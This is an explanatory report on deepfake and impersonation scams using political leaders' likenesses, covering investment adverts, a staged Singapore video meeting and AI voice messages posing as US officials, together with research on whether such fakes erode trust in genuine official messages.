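# Scams That Impersonate Political Leaders and Public Trust in Official Communications

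## What official trust signals are and what losing trust means

Scams that impersonate political leaders are a kind of impersonation fraud, in which a criminal pretends to be, or to be endorsed by, a person or body the victim trusts. Some scammers put a prime minister's face in an advert for a fake investment scheme. Others write or call in a minister's name and ask for money. Victims lose money, and governments may lose public trust if people who have seen enough fakes begin to doubt real announcements, including emergency warnings. Nobody has settled whether this loss of trust occurs or how large it is.

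Someone who sees a video on social media of their prime minister talking to the camera has to decide whether it is genuine. In August 2024, New Zealanders had good reason to suspect a fake. Complaints had surged from people who clicked on scam adverts, some of which used faked videos of politicians. The country's financial regulator, the Financial Markets Authority, listed adverts with pictures of the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, among recent examples in its *Deepfake video scam warning* (2024).

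On 12 March 2026, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave his first press briefing since the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Social media users shared a screenshot in which his hand seemed to have six fingers, and took it as proof that he was dead and that AI had made the video. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026), a PolitiFact fact-check, found five fingers on each hand throughout the footage. Netanyahu then posted a video from a café in which he held his hands up to the camera, but some viewers doubted that one too, arguing that his coffee should have spilled. War rumours fed these doubts, which have no known link to investment scams, but they show that a genuine video can fail to persuade. In the reverse case, in October 2026, someone used AI to alter a clip of the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, so that he appeared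 to fall off a stage. Full Fact corrected it in *Video of Australian Prime Minister collapsing face-first off stage is AI-generated* (2026).

### Signals anyone can copy, and signals that are hard to copy

An official trust signal is any cue people use to judge whether a message comes from the authority it names. The viewers who counted Netanyahu's fingers used his body as the signal. Other people look at a seal, a sender name or a web address. How well a cue protects against fraud depends on how much a faker needs to reproduce it.

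| Signal | What a faker needs | Why it can fail the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Face or voice | Public recordings and an AI tool | A convincing likeness says nothing about whether the person spoke |
| Seal or letterhead | A copy of the image | Real and fake messages carry the same picture |
| Sender name on a text or call | A service that lets the sender choose the name | A fake can appear beside earlier genuine messages |
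| Government web domain | Control of the address, for instance through a break-in | Lookalike addresses exist, and a reposted clip carries no address |
| Government-only alert channel | Access to the sending system | Staff can send a false alert by mistake |
| Digital signature (a code computed from the file with a secret key) | The signer's key | It helps only people whose device checks it |

Fraudsters rarely rely on one cue. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) sorts the cues they copy into five groups: voices and faces, institutional cues such as job titles, contextual details about the victim, social proof such as other people on a group call, and marks of provenance such as spoofed credentials. Most of these groups are in the upper half of the table.

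A trust signal that is hard to copy can still be hijacked. In March 2022 hackers put a deepfake of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, announcing surrender on a Ukrainian news website, and changed a television channel's news ticker to match. The fake was poor and Zelensky quickly debunked it. But Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* that the hack meant viewers could not rely on where the video appeared, which is the usual guide to whether a video is true.

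The café video shows a different limit. Netanyahu posted it on his own X account, but that did not help with viewers who thought the Israeli government itself was faking him. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the question "where did this come from?" with "does it look fake?". A signature or official hosting shows where a file came from, but neither answer satisfies someone who distrusts the source. Checking also takes effort. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the digital-security group Citizen Lab, told the New York Times that "verifying everything is incredibly exhausting, and not everyone can afford doing it", as quoted in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026).

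People can also judge a message by what it asks for, regardless of how it looks. After a fraud that used a faked video call with Singapore's prime minister, the Singapore Police Force said in *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) that the country's officials never ask anyone to transfer money or disclose bank logins by email, phone or video call. Under that rule, such a request reveals the scam however convincing the fake face is. The rule doesn't help people spot a faked announcement that asks for neither.

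### What a deepfake is and what making one takes

A deepfake is audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. Deepfake techniques include swapping a face, matching a speaker's lips to new words, cloning a voice and generating a whole scene from a written description. Cropping a news clip or correcting its colours does not count, because the clip still shows what happened.

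Gazis and colleagues describe the traditional route in five steps. The maker collects footage of the target, isolates and aligns the face, trains or adapts a model on it, generates the new frames or speech, and then blends and compresses the result, which hides many of the flaws. General-purpose video generators now make much of this work unnecessary. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, made 2,420 five-second synthetic clips of people speaking in public. They paid for access to the commercial generators through a single online platform and ran three freely downloadable ones on data-centre graphics chips, taking between 3 and 33 minutes per clip on one chip. The platform's restrictions kept them from making clips of official statements with the commercial tools, so they used the downloadable ones for those.

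*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes systems that clone a voice from as little as three seconds of recording, and hours of recorded speech by every head of government are publicly available.

Shykula and colleagues then mixed their clips with real ones and asked an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, to sort them. The volunteers identified 52.6% of the fakes, about chance, and 76.0% of the real clips. They identified only 25.2% of the clips from one generator, which worked from a single frame of real footage. That is roughly the rate at which they wrongly called real clips fake (24.0%), so they could not tell its clips from real ones. The clips were short and silent, and only a minority showed public figures, so the result probably understates how well people judge a long, talking video of a leader they see every week.

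In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites, people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker in 80% of cases. That figure measures how people judge whose voice they are hearing, and listeners are better at telling whether a machine produced it.

### Doubting more is different from judging better

When people say that fakes have made the public "more sceptical", they may mean that people now catch more fakes or that they now reject more messages of every kind. Discernment is the ability to tell genuine messages from fakes, which is different from believing more or fewer messages overall. The two can be separated using people's ratings of how genuine each item seems on a scale from 0 to 1, where T is the average rating of genuine items and F is the average rating of fakes.

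- Discernment = T − F
- Skepticism bias = (1 − T) − F, the error on genuine items minus the error on fakes

If T is 0.7 and F is 0.3, discernment is 0.4 and the bias is zero. If a scare about fakes then lowers both ratings by 0.1, to 0.6 and 0.2, discernment is still 0.4 but the bias rises to 0.2. People now catch more fakes but also reject more genuine messages, and a test that uses only fakes would show only the improvement.

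Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, used these two measures to pool results from 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People distinguished true news from false well, with a gap of 1.12 standard deviations between their ratings of the two. They were also somewhat better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones, by 0.32 standard deviations. So people usually err by doubting too much, at least with news stories in online experiments. Official messages may differ, since a tax office or a flood agency does not have the reputation of a newspaper.

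Undue mistrust means judging a genuine message to be fake, and it has many causes. In the same pooled data, people were markedly more doubtful of news that did not suit their politics, a doubt that arises without any fakes. Spillover is the narrower case in which fakes make people doubt genuine messages, so a study has to show that the fakes caused the doubt.

The most suggestive measurement so far comes from an online game in which players label speech clips as real or machine-made. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compared 1,768 players with 472 who played the same game in 2021. Accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, which Müller and Choong interpret as growing distrust of authentic speech. The result is consistent with spillover but does not prove it. Players chose to take part, so the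 two groups may differ, and the 2026 game drew some of its genuine clips from a collection newer than the 2021 study. The clips also weren't presented as government messages.

Teaching people about fakes does not have to make them more doubtful. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that short tips about specific visual flaws helped people spot deepfake images without making them doubt authentic ones more.

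### Three things that go by the name of trust

Suppose a government texts everyone in a valley to leave before nightfall because a dam may fail. One resident has been reading about scam texts in the prime minister's name. Her opinion of the government hasn't changed, but she takes this text for another fake. She leaves anyway when she sees water on the road. Her neighbour has just watched a minister resign over bribes and thinks the whole cabinet is corrupt, but he is sure the text is real and leaves too. A third resident approves of the government and believes the text, but stays because he will not abandon his animals.

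The first resident stopped believing that a message came from the authority named in it. The neighbour lost confidence in the institution, and the third person was unwilling to act. In each case the other two kinds of trust held, so a study that measures one kind does not measure the others.

Most opinion polls track confidence in an institution. Ahmed, Masood and colleagues (2025), in *False failures, real distrust*, measured it by asking people to rate one statement from 1 to 5: "I do not trust the government to do the right thing". Americans who saw an AI-made picture of a collapsed bridge scored 3.48 on distrust, against 3.19 for those who saw nothing. In Singapore, the two groups did not differ. Because the comparison group saw no picture, the American result may reflect bad news about a bridge as much as anything particular to fakes. Participants also did not have to judge an official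 message.

Belief in a message is hard to measure on its own. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) used a common scale that averages how "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" a video seems. A viewer who is sure that the prime minister is really speaking, and equally sure that he is lying, gets a middling score, as does a viewer who has no idea whether the video is real.

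Even a firm belief about whether a message is authentic does not fully determine how it influences people. In the three experiments of *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, participants watched a deepfake in which someone seemed to confess to wrongdoing. Watching it made even those who said they knew it was fake think the person more guilty. A general warning that deepfakes exist made participants think the person less guilty, although it did not make them more likely to call the video fake. If such warnings affect genuine messages in the same way, they could make an official statement less influential even among people who say they think it is real.

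### The claim as a chain of four links

The worry about leader scams is a claim about causes, and it has four links.

1. People meet the fakes.
2. They conclude that fakes are common.
3. They doubt genuine messages.
4. They fail to act on genuine messages that they would otherwise have followed.

Fraud complaints, police cases and surveys of who has seen a scam advert give evidence of whether people meet the fakes. Polls on how common people think fakes are give evidence of what they conclude, and probability theory shows how far such a conclusion should lower belief in any one message. Most of the experiments study doubt by showing people deepfakes, or warnings about them, and then testing reactions to real material. Research on the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by falsely calling true evidence against them fake, also concerns doubt, although in that research a politician's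 denial prompts it. Studies of evacuations and emergency alerts give evidence about action, but in many of them the doubt comes from earlier warnings that proved wrong rather than from impostors. No published study appears to follow the same people through all four links.

The proportions at each link in the chain multiply, so the overall effect may be small. If 60% of a population sees the fakes, 70% of those people conclude that fakes are common, 30% of those doubt a particular genuine warning, and 20% of the doubters ignore it when they would otherwise have obeyed, then about 2.5% of the population ignores the warning because of the fakes. These figures are invented, and the true ones could be much higher or lower. Strong evidence for one link, such as millions of people seeing scam adverts, is only weak evidence of how many people end up ignoring a warning. In an evacuation, though, 2.5%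 could still be a great many people.

People can also conclude that fakes are common without ever seeing one, because newspapers, banks and governments keep telling them so. Twomey and colleagues studied 4,869 tweets about deepfakes from the first months of the war in Ukraine and found that much of the misinformation consisted of people calling real footage fake. They concluded that efforts to raise awareness of deepfakes may undermine trust in legitimate videos. Where that happens, stopping the scams would not be enough to restore trust.

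Doubt can also be useful when it leads people to check a message. Singapore's police ask anyone who is unsure about a message to call a helpline, 1799, at any hour. Someone who doubts a genuine instruction, calls, and then follows it has lost a few minutes, but a survey that measures only doubt would count her the same as someone who deleted the message.

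## How scammers use a leader's face, voice and name

Scammers use leaders in three main ways, which differ most in how many people they reach. Adverts on social media go to hundreds of thousands of people in the hope that a few will pay. A staged video meeting targets one rich person. Texts and cloned voices in an official's name go to people who could plausibly hear from that official. Adverts are the fakes people are most likely to see, which matters if fakes of leaders do erode public trust. Hardly anyone will be invited to a fake meeting with a prime minister, though many may read about someone who was.

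### Adverts that lead to a trading site

The adverts work in much the same way in New Zealand, Britain and Singapore. New Zealand's FMA set out the steps:

1. Scammers buy adverts on social media and news sites. One type put a picture of a politician beside an invented quote, such as a promise from Christopher Luxon that every citizen could retire at 45. Others used a headline that pension payments would stop, or a deepfake interview in which Winston Peters, then deputy prime minister, talked about an investment opportunity.
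2. The advert links to a fake article made to look like the work of a real news organisation, with more false quotes from politicians.
3. The article links to a website for an investment platform, where readers type their contact details into a form.
4. A caller who claims to be a broker asks for a small first investment, around US$250.
5. The caller then asks for more. Many victims believe they have made a profit, but when they try to take money out, the scammers demand fees and invented taxes.

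The first payment hardly varies. In an advert from January 2024, a fake Rishi Sunak spoke of starting with $200. A former police officer in Belfast put the equivalent of $250 into each of two schemes in 2025, and a retired woman in Yorkshire paid £200 in 2026. Either the same people run many of these schemes or different groups copy each other's scripts. The small sum also shows that scammers need the leader's face only to get a phone number and perhaps the first £200. After that, they persuade the victim by phone.

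A faked head of government can make promises that would be implausible from a celebrity. *Over 100 Deep-Faked Rishi Sunak Ads Found on Meta's Advertising Platform* (2024), a report by Fenimore Harper, a British media research firm whose founder once advised Downing Street on communications, transcribes two of the adverts. In one from December 2023, a faked BBC newsreader introduces a speech by a faked Sunak, who was then prime minister. He says the government has spent £2 billion on an automated trading programme to help people with rising prices, and that it is free to British citizens, who will pay no tax on the income. A celebrity could recommend an investment, but only a prime minister could plausibly exempt it from tax and present it as government help with inflation.

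In the January 2024 version, the newsreader says the public is outraged that Sunak has secretly earned huge sums from a project meant for ordinary people. The fake Sunak replies that he and his circle were only testing it, because he had no moral right to test it on citizens, and his confession serves as a testimonial for the project.

Later that year scammers moved on to Keir Starmer, who became prime minister in July. Fenimore Harper's *43% of Meta Ads about Starmer Contain Harmful Financial Disinformation* describes an advert in which a fake Starmer announces the launch of a "National Invest Platform" and calls it official. In another, a fake Prince William says that the whole royal family supports the prime minister's initiative.

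On 19 October 2026 the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, a government body, warned of deepfake adverts on Facebook and Instagram featuring the prime minister, Narendra Modi, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and the chief ministers of states. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public* (2026), the adverts promised financial help under welfare schemes that do not exist, and victims lost money through UPI, the country's instant-payment system. Many genuine Indian schemes carry the prime minister's title, so these adverts resemble real government messages much more closely than adverts for trading robots do. People who learn to ignore the fakes could easily miss a benefit they are entitled to.

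Scammers can also gain credibility by showing a politician attacking the authorities. In June 2026, adverts on X showed Nigel Farage, leader of Reform UK, in a fabricated confrontation with Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England. The clips imitated BBC footage and led to websites made to look like news sites, according to IBTimes UK's *Nigel Farage Slams Deepfake X Ads*. The Bank of England issued warnings and tried to have the fakes removed, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Used in Investment Scams Targeting UK Public* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public log of AI incidents.

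The Yorkshire retiree had seen a video of this kind on Instagram. *Investment scams surge*, Lipson's article for the consumer group Which?, calls her Kate. In the video, Farage appeared to accuse Bailey, on the BBC debate programme Question Time, of hiding from the public that people could earn millions by investing. Bailey stormed off to applause, and Farage gave out a phone number, which Kate rang.

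That story sells the investment by presenting the central bank as keeping secrets from viewers. A viewer who never rings the number could still come away thinking worse of the Bank. This would damage confidence in the institution without making anyone doubt that a message is genuine. None of the accounts of these adverts includes data on whether this happens.

### How victims of the adverts find out

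Kate paid her £200 by credit card to a firm called KnightPips. Her contact there, who gave his name as Daniel, told her the next day that the Iran war was pushing up oil prices and that she should invest in oil. She asked why the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, had no record of the firm. He said the firm could not register because it traded in dollars. He also predicted that her bank would advise against the investment if she asked about it.

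She then tried to send a total of £17,000. After Daniel said the money had not arrived, she began to have doubts and rang her bank, which stopped the payments. She learned only afterwards that Farage had not appeared on Question Time for more than a year.

The Belfast victim, called Karen in *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease* (Cavaglieri, 2025), saw two videos on the same day. One showed Starmer with the broadcaster Piers Morgan, and the other showed Martin Lewis, a well-known consumer adviser, apparently promoting the same bonds. She took them for news and entered her details. The callers talked her into installing software that let them see her computer, so they knew the £2,000 they asked for next was all she had. Her bank warned her about scams as she made the transfers, but she went ahead. She contacted the bank and the police when the scammers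 urged her to take out a loan. She lost £2,350, which she eventually recovered after Which? took up her case.

Both women became suspicious over money, late in the scheme and long after the politician had dropped out of it. Neither detected the fraud from the video, which fits the experiments in which people could barely tell synthetic clips from real ones. This also means it would be hard to count people who "fell for a deepfake", since the deepfake was only the first in a series of calls that deceived them.

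Daniel's remark about the bank matters to the wider question of trust because it prepared Kate to disbelieve a genuine warning before she received it. This is a direct case of fraud producing doubt about a real message, although the doubt came from a salesman and concerned a bank. The remark failed to stop her from ringing the bank.

Looking up an advert's claims does not always expose the scam. The New Zealand woman in the FMA warning looked up the company behind her advert and found what seemed to be a legitimate broker. In 2024 Fenimore Harper searched Google for Immediate Edge, the platform in the Starmer adverts, and found the scammers' own praise of it at the top of the results, above the complaints. Some people who left angry reviews had realised that the investment was a scam but still seemed to think that Starmer had endorsed it, which gives them a reason to distrust the prime minister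 himself.

### How many adverts there are

The best counts come from Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of adverts about politics and social issues on Facebook and Instagram. Fenimore Harper searched it for the month from 8 December 2023 to 8 January 2024 and found 143 adverts with a faked Sunak on 75 pages. Some of the pages seemed to belong to real businesses, including a printing company in Bangladesh, so scammers had probably hijacked their advertising accounts. The buyers spent up to £12,929 on the adverts.

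For the period from 5 July 2024, the day after the general election, to 5 August, Fenimore Harper found 595 adverts that mentioned Starmer as prime minister, and 259 of them (43%) were part of the scam. Their buyers paid up to about £21,000 in 14 currencies, only £99 of it in pounds.

Fenimore Harper estimated that the Sunak adverts reached up to 462,000 people and the Starmer adverts up to 891,834. Both figures are upper estimates, because Meta gives a range for each advert and the firm added up the tops of the ranges. The ranges also count impressions, the number of times an advert appeared on a screen, so one person who saw five adverts counts five times. Even at face value, 891,834 people are a little over 1% of the British population. The figures could also be too low, because Meta's ad library misses some political adverts.

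The 43% figure is a share of adverts, not views. It comes from a month when the parties had just finished campaigning and had little reason to buy adverts about the prime minister, so it would probably have been lower in the spring.

Meta disputed the alarm over the Sunak adverts. GadgetBlog's *Facebook was inundated with deepfaked ads impersonating UK’s Prime Minister* repeats a spokesperson's statement to the Guardian that Meta had disabled the "vast majority" before the report came out and that less than 0.5% of UK users saw any individual advert that went live. That percentage applies to each advert separately. The share of users who saw at least one of the 143 could be several times higher, so Meta's figure does not rule out Fenimore Harper's.

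The Sunak adverts may not have been the first to put a British politician at the centre of such a scam, although Fenimore Harper thought they were. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) found faked videos of politicians, including Sunak and Starmer, that circulated on Facebook and Instagram under the brand name Quantum AI from 2022 to early 2024. The videos had around one million views in the United Kingdom. One was an altered version of a real speech about energy that Starmer gave in Scotland.

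All these counts are more than two years old. More recent evidence shows that such scams continue but is less clear about their scale. In autumn 2025, according to Cavaglieri, Fenimore Harper again found dozens of live adverts for Quantum AI, some leading to fake BBC articles with deepfakes of Martin Lewis and the businessman Peter Jones. Cavaglieri lists both politicians and celebrities among scammers' favourite faces in 2025, including Starmer, Farage, Lewis, Morgan, Elon Musk and Richard Branson.

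The most detailed recent count concerns Singapore. The security company Group-IB investigated adverts on Google that led to fake news pages with the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, or K. Shanmugam, who became coordinating minister for national security in May 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Singapore Officials Impersonated in Sophisticated Investment Scam* summarises what it found:

- 28 advertiser accounts that Google had verified, most of them in the names of individuals in Bulgaria
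- 52 intermediate web domains that passed visitors along and hid the final destination
- 119 domains that imitated mainstream news sites, one of which carried a deepfake of Wong promoting a programme called "Immediate Era"
- an estimated 3,808 people in Singapore who clicked on the adverts in one month, of whom 685 reached the scam sites

The Singapore campaign's 3,808 clicks are a much stricter measure than the 891,834 impressions, so the gap between the two figures doesn't mean the campaign was tiny. The scammers showed the adverts only to internet addresses in Singapore and hid the scam pages from anyone who seemed to be investigating. That may help explain why fewer than one in five of those who clicked got through, and it also makes such campaigns hard for outsiders to count. Victims who got through were sent to a currency-trading platform registered in Mauritius, whose licence made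 it look respectable and whose staff blocked withdrawals with bureaucratic excuses.

### The fabricated meeting on the Strait of Hormuz

In May 2026 scammers took at least S$4.9 million from one man in Singapore by staging a fake government meeting for him. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) puts the loss at US$3.8 million. The Singapore Police Force published its account, *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), within hours after he discovered the fraud, and described footage of the meeting two days later.

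The scam began when someone using the profile photo of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, sent the victim a WhatsApp message telling them to attend a meeting with the prime minister. The victim then received an email in Wong's name from an account with Proton, a private email provider. It asked for urgent financial help over the situation in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which much of the Gulf's oil travels. There was a war in Iran that year, so an urgent government request for money was not implausible.

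The email came with a letter of guarantee on what looked like official paper. It had Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's signature and a promise that the Singapore government would repay the money within 15 business days. The forged letter made the victim think he was making a short loan to a state with an excellent credit record, so he saw no need to judge whether an investment was any good.

The scammers also sent a non-disclosure agreement, which he signed. In similar cases, scammers asked for a copy of the target's identity card too. The police do not say what the agreement was for, but it was probably meant to discourage him from asking a colleague, a lawyer or a bank manager whether the request made sense, because he believed he had promised the government secrecy.

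The victim then joined a Zoom call. According to the Singapore Police Force, the people on screen appeared to include President Tharman Shanmugaratnam, Prime Minister Wong, the minister Indranee Rajah, Canada's foreign minister, a senior diplomatic adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates, and representatives of Singapore's central bank, the investment company BlackRock and Dubai's financial centre. Someone introduced the victim as one of the private-sector participants. The officials gave briefings on the strait, and the prime minister acknowledged the victim's attendance in his closing remarks.

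After the call, a scammer posing as a lawyer contacted the victim and persuaded him to make a series of transfers to a company bank account. The fake officials on the call did not have to ask for money themselves.

Later he felt something was wrong. On 14 May he contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet and learned that there had been no meeting.

When police studied the footage, they found three signs of fakery:

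- The speech did not match the speakers' lips, which suggests that the scammers laid new audio over existing video.
- All the speech came through one account during the whole call, although the participants seemed to be in different places.
- The background was distorted, and part of the Zoom logo was hidden in a way that did not fit with the people in front of it.

These signs suggest that the scammers played a recording into the call rather than faking a live conversation. They hid this limitation by staging a formal briefing by heads of state, where a guest expects to listen. The only part they had to make for this victim was the prime minister's closing thanks. The victim might have ended the fraud by asking the president a question, but doing so would have been rude.

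The leader's face was one of many official trust signals that supported each other. The Secretary's message gave a reason for the email, the signature on the letter gave a reason for the prime minister to appear, and the foreign minister and the financiers made it look as if others had already checked. The weakest signals were outside the video. The email address belonged to a private service and the payment went to a company's bank account, neither of which fits a government borrowing money.

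Victims usually discover the scam only when they check with the person being impersonated or when the scammers ask for further transfers. The Singapore Police Force described this pattern in a 6 May advisory about earlier cases, so the method was public eight days before this victim made his call. He may have paid before the advisory came out, since the published account doesn't date the transfers. On 9 May, police also arrested and charged three people over suspected SIM card offences linked to the earlier cases.

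The police think the scammers choose business professionals who have dealt with government officials before. Previous contact makes an invitation from the Cabinet Secretary believable. It also means the target may know how to reach him, which is how this fraud was exposed and perhaps why the scammers used a secrecy agreement.

Ordinary impersonation of officials in Singapore takes much less from each victim. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Government Officials Impersonation Scams Involving Cash Transfers Or Deposits* (2026) reports at least 68 cases and S$5.4 million in losses since April 2026, or about S$79,000 a case, for one variant in which callers start by posing as staff of companies such as banks. The Ministry of Law's *Advisory on Government Officials Impersonation Scams* describes another variant, in which callers pass victims on to supposed ministry officials. At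 least 98 such cases since February 2026 have led to losses of S$8.5 million. One fake meeting took nearly as much as all 68 cases of the first variant, and there is no sign that the victims in those cases saw a leader.

### Texts and voice messages in an official's name

American officials have faced a less conspicuous version of these scams, in which the impostors often want access more than money. On 15 May 2025 the FBI warned that since April impostors had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. Many of the targets were current or former senior officials, or people those officials knew. By December the FBI had traced the activity back to 2023. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), dated 19 December, lists members of Congress, cabinet-level officials, White House staff and state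 officials among the people impersonated, and officials' relatives and acquaintances among the targets.

The approach has few steps. The impostor sends a text, chats briefly about something the target knows well and almost immediately asks to continue on an encrypted app such as Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. There the conversation may turn to trade or security policy, a possible meeting with the president, or a seat on a company's board. Then the impostor asks for something:

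- an authentication code, which lets the impostor copy the target's contact list
- personal details or a copy of a document such as a passport
- a transfer of money to an overseas bank
- an introduction to someone else the target knows

In direct messages, an official's rank serves a different purpose from a prime minister's face in an advert. It gives the target a reason to accept a message from an unknown number, move the conversation somewhere private and try to please the sender. A cloned voice helps, but a text can work without one.

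The request for contacts lets the scheme spread. The FBI warned in May that impostors who got into an official's account could use the contact information there to target other officials and their associates. The next message may then come from the official's real account, so checking the sender's number, which would have exposed the first message, would make this one look genuine.

In July 2025 a State Department cable described an impostor who used AI to pose as Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, and contacted foreign and American officials. Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* (2025) quotes the cable's assessment that the campaign posed "no direct cyber threat to the department", although information people had shared with third parties could be at risk if the impostor compromised them. Earlier that year someone made a fake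 video of Rubio saying he wanted to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. That video looks like political mischief, since a public clip would not help a fraudster get a login code.

The FBI's notices do not include the number of victims, the total losses, or how targets recognized the messages as fake. Still, the scam has obvious weak points. The first message comes from an unfamiliar number, the request to change apps comes too soon, and calling the official on a number found elsewhere shows whether the message is real. Real officials use the same apps, though, so a request to change apps proves little by itself.

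The warnings also advise anyone who hears from someone claiming to be a senior US official to "not assume it is authentic". This is sensible advice for people who get very few such messages, but it means that genuine officials must now prove who they are to people they contact for the first time.

### What the loss figures include

Reported losses to fraud are very large, but none of the main totals shows how much went to scammers who used a leader's likeness. Official US figures for 2025 come from two sources. The Federal Trade Commission, the country's consumer-protection agency, collects fraud reports of every kind (FTC, 2026), while the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, covers complaints about internet crime. For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup instead asked a representative sample of 5,173 adults whether anyone had deceived them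 into losing money.

| Source | What the figure covers | US losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | All reported fraud | About $16 billion |
| FTC | All imposter scams | $3.5 billion |
| FTC | Government impersonators only | About $920 million |
| FBI | All complaints | $20.9 billion |
| FBI | Investment fraud | $8.6 billion |
| FBI | Government impersonation | $798 million |
| FBI | Complaints of any type that involved AI | $893 million |
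| Gallup | All scams, reported or not (estimate) | $68 billion |

Statistics on government impersonation mostly cover scams that don't impersonate political leaders. The FTC says that reports of government impostors rose by 40% in 2025 partly because of texts about unpaid road tolls. The FBI's category includes fake messages from senior officials, but also criminals who pose as Chinese police to frighten Chinese speakers in the United States. MeriTalk (2026) reported the category's $798 million total alongside the senior-official campaign. Readers could conclude that fake cabinet members took all of that money, but the FBI's figures don't support this.

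The adverts probably fall outside the category. Someone who loses money on a trading site after watching a fake prime minister has suffered investment fraud, and the FBI would probably record it that way. Investment fraud is more than ten times as costly as government impersonation in the FBI's data, but most of it has no known connection with politicians. The FBI says scammers often make contact through texts, social media, adverts or dating apps, then steer people to supposed trading experts.

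The count of complaints that involved AI covers all types of crime and presumably depends on victims knowing that AI was used, so it doesn't settle the matter either. Kate would have reported an AI scam only because she later learned that the Question Time clip was fake.

Official figures differ on how fast government impersonation is growing. According to MeriTalk, complaints to the FBI rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025 and losses rose from $406 million to $798 million, so both nearly doubled. The FTC recorded a rise in losses of about 17% over the same period, from $789 million to $920 million. The two agencies receive reports from different people, and a change in who reports can be mistaken for a change in crime. The FTC's database takes reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion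 to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Adding the two agencies' totals together could therefore count some losses twice.

Gallup's estimate is much larger because it counts people who never complained to the authorities. It found that 6% of adults, about 15.1 million people, lost money to a scam in 2025, and that only 13% of scams were reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. The median loss was $500, but the mean was $5,578 because a few people lost tens of thousands of dollars. Only about 310 people in the sample lost money, so a handful of very large losses could change the $68 billion estimate considerably. The survey's funders include Meta and JPMorganChase, which have an interest in how the public sees scams. The estimate covers fake rental listings, job offers and online shops, and has no separate figure for scams that impersonate leaders.

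Investment fraud losses in Britain rose 40% to £221.5 million in 2025, according to figures from the banking trade body UK Finance that Lipson reports. These figures also do not show which victims had first seen an impersonation of a politician.

Scam attempts may affect public trust more than losses do, since people can grow wary without losing money. Gallup found that 41% of American adults receive a scam attempt every day. Most people who delete fake toll notices every day have probably never seen a scam that impersonates a president, but the toll notices also claim to come from the government.

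## How fakes change the odds that a message is genuine

Someone who deletes a fake toll notice every morning has reason to doubt the next text from the government. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a careful receiver would doubt it. Real people may doubt it more or less than that, and surveys and experiments have to measure the difference.

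### What a careful receiver would conclude

Suppose a message arrives and passes the receiver's checks, which may amount to no more than a glance at the face or the sender name. The probability that it is genuine is

P(genuine | passes) = (g × a) ÷ (g × a + (1 − g) × b)

- g is the share of genuine messages among all those sent, before anyone checks anything
- a is the share of genuine messages that pass
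- b is the share of fakes that pass

Suppose all genuine messages pass as genuine and so do 80% of fakes, which is close to the rate that Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found for cloned voices in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. If there are nine genuine messages for every fake, then 90 genuine messages and 8 fakes pass out of every 100 messages. The probability that a message that passes is genuine is 90/98, or about 92%. If fakes are as common as genuine messages, 50 genuine messages and 40 fakes pass, and the probability falls to about 56%, even though the fakes are no more convincing than before.

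If scammers try just as hard on a channel that lets through only 1% of fakes, such as an alert system that only the government can operate, one fake arrives for every 100 genuine messages, and the probability that a message is genuine returns to about 99%.

Passing a check multiplies the odds that a message is genuine by a ÷ b, where a is the share of genuine messages that pass and b is the share of fakes that pass. For the leader's face this is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, so seeing the face is only weak evidence that the message is genuine. For the alert channel it is 100. How much a receiver doubts a message should therefore depend on the channel as well as the number of fakes, and many scam adverts on Facebook are no reason to doubt an alert that scammers cannot send.

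The odds also depend on what question the receiver asks. Listeners in the same voice study were right only about 60% of the time when they had to say whether a machine had made the voice, but that lets through only about 40% of fakes. If genuine and fake messages are equally common, the probability that an accepted message is genuine rises from 56% to 71%.

In practice, checks also reject some genuine messages. When Wegmann and colleagues laid a faint, drifting copy of a video over the original, viewers found it less credible, although the words were the same. A bad connection could make a minister's genuine statement less credible in the same way. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), viewers judged whether clips showed the person named. They accepted 26.7% of the fakes and rejected 11.8% of the genuine clips. The table applies the formula to those rates and to the ones Shykula and colleagues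 measured with silent five-second clips.

| Check | Genuine that pass | Fakes that pass | P(genuine), nine genuine per fake | P(genuine), equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100% | 80% | 92% | 56% |
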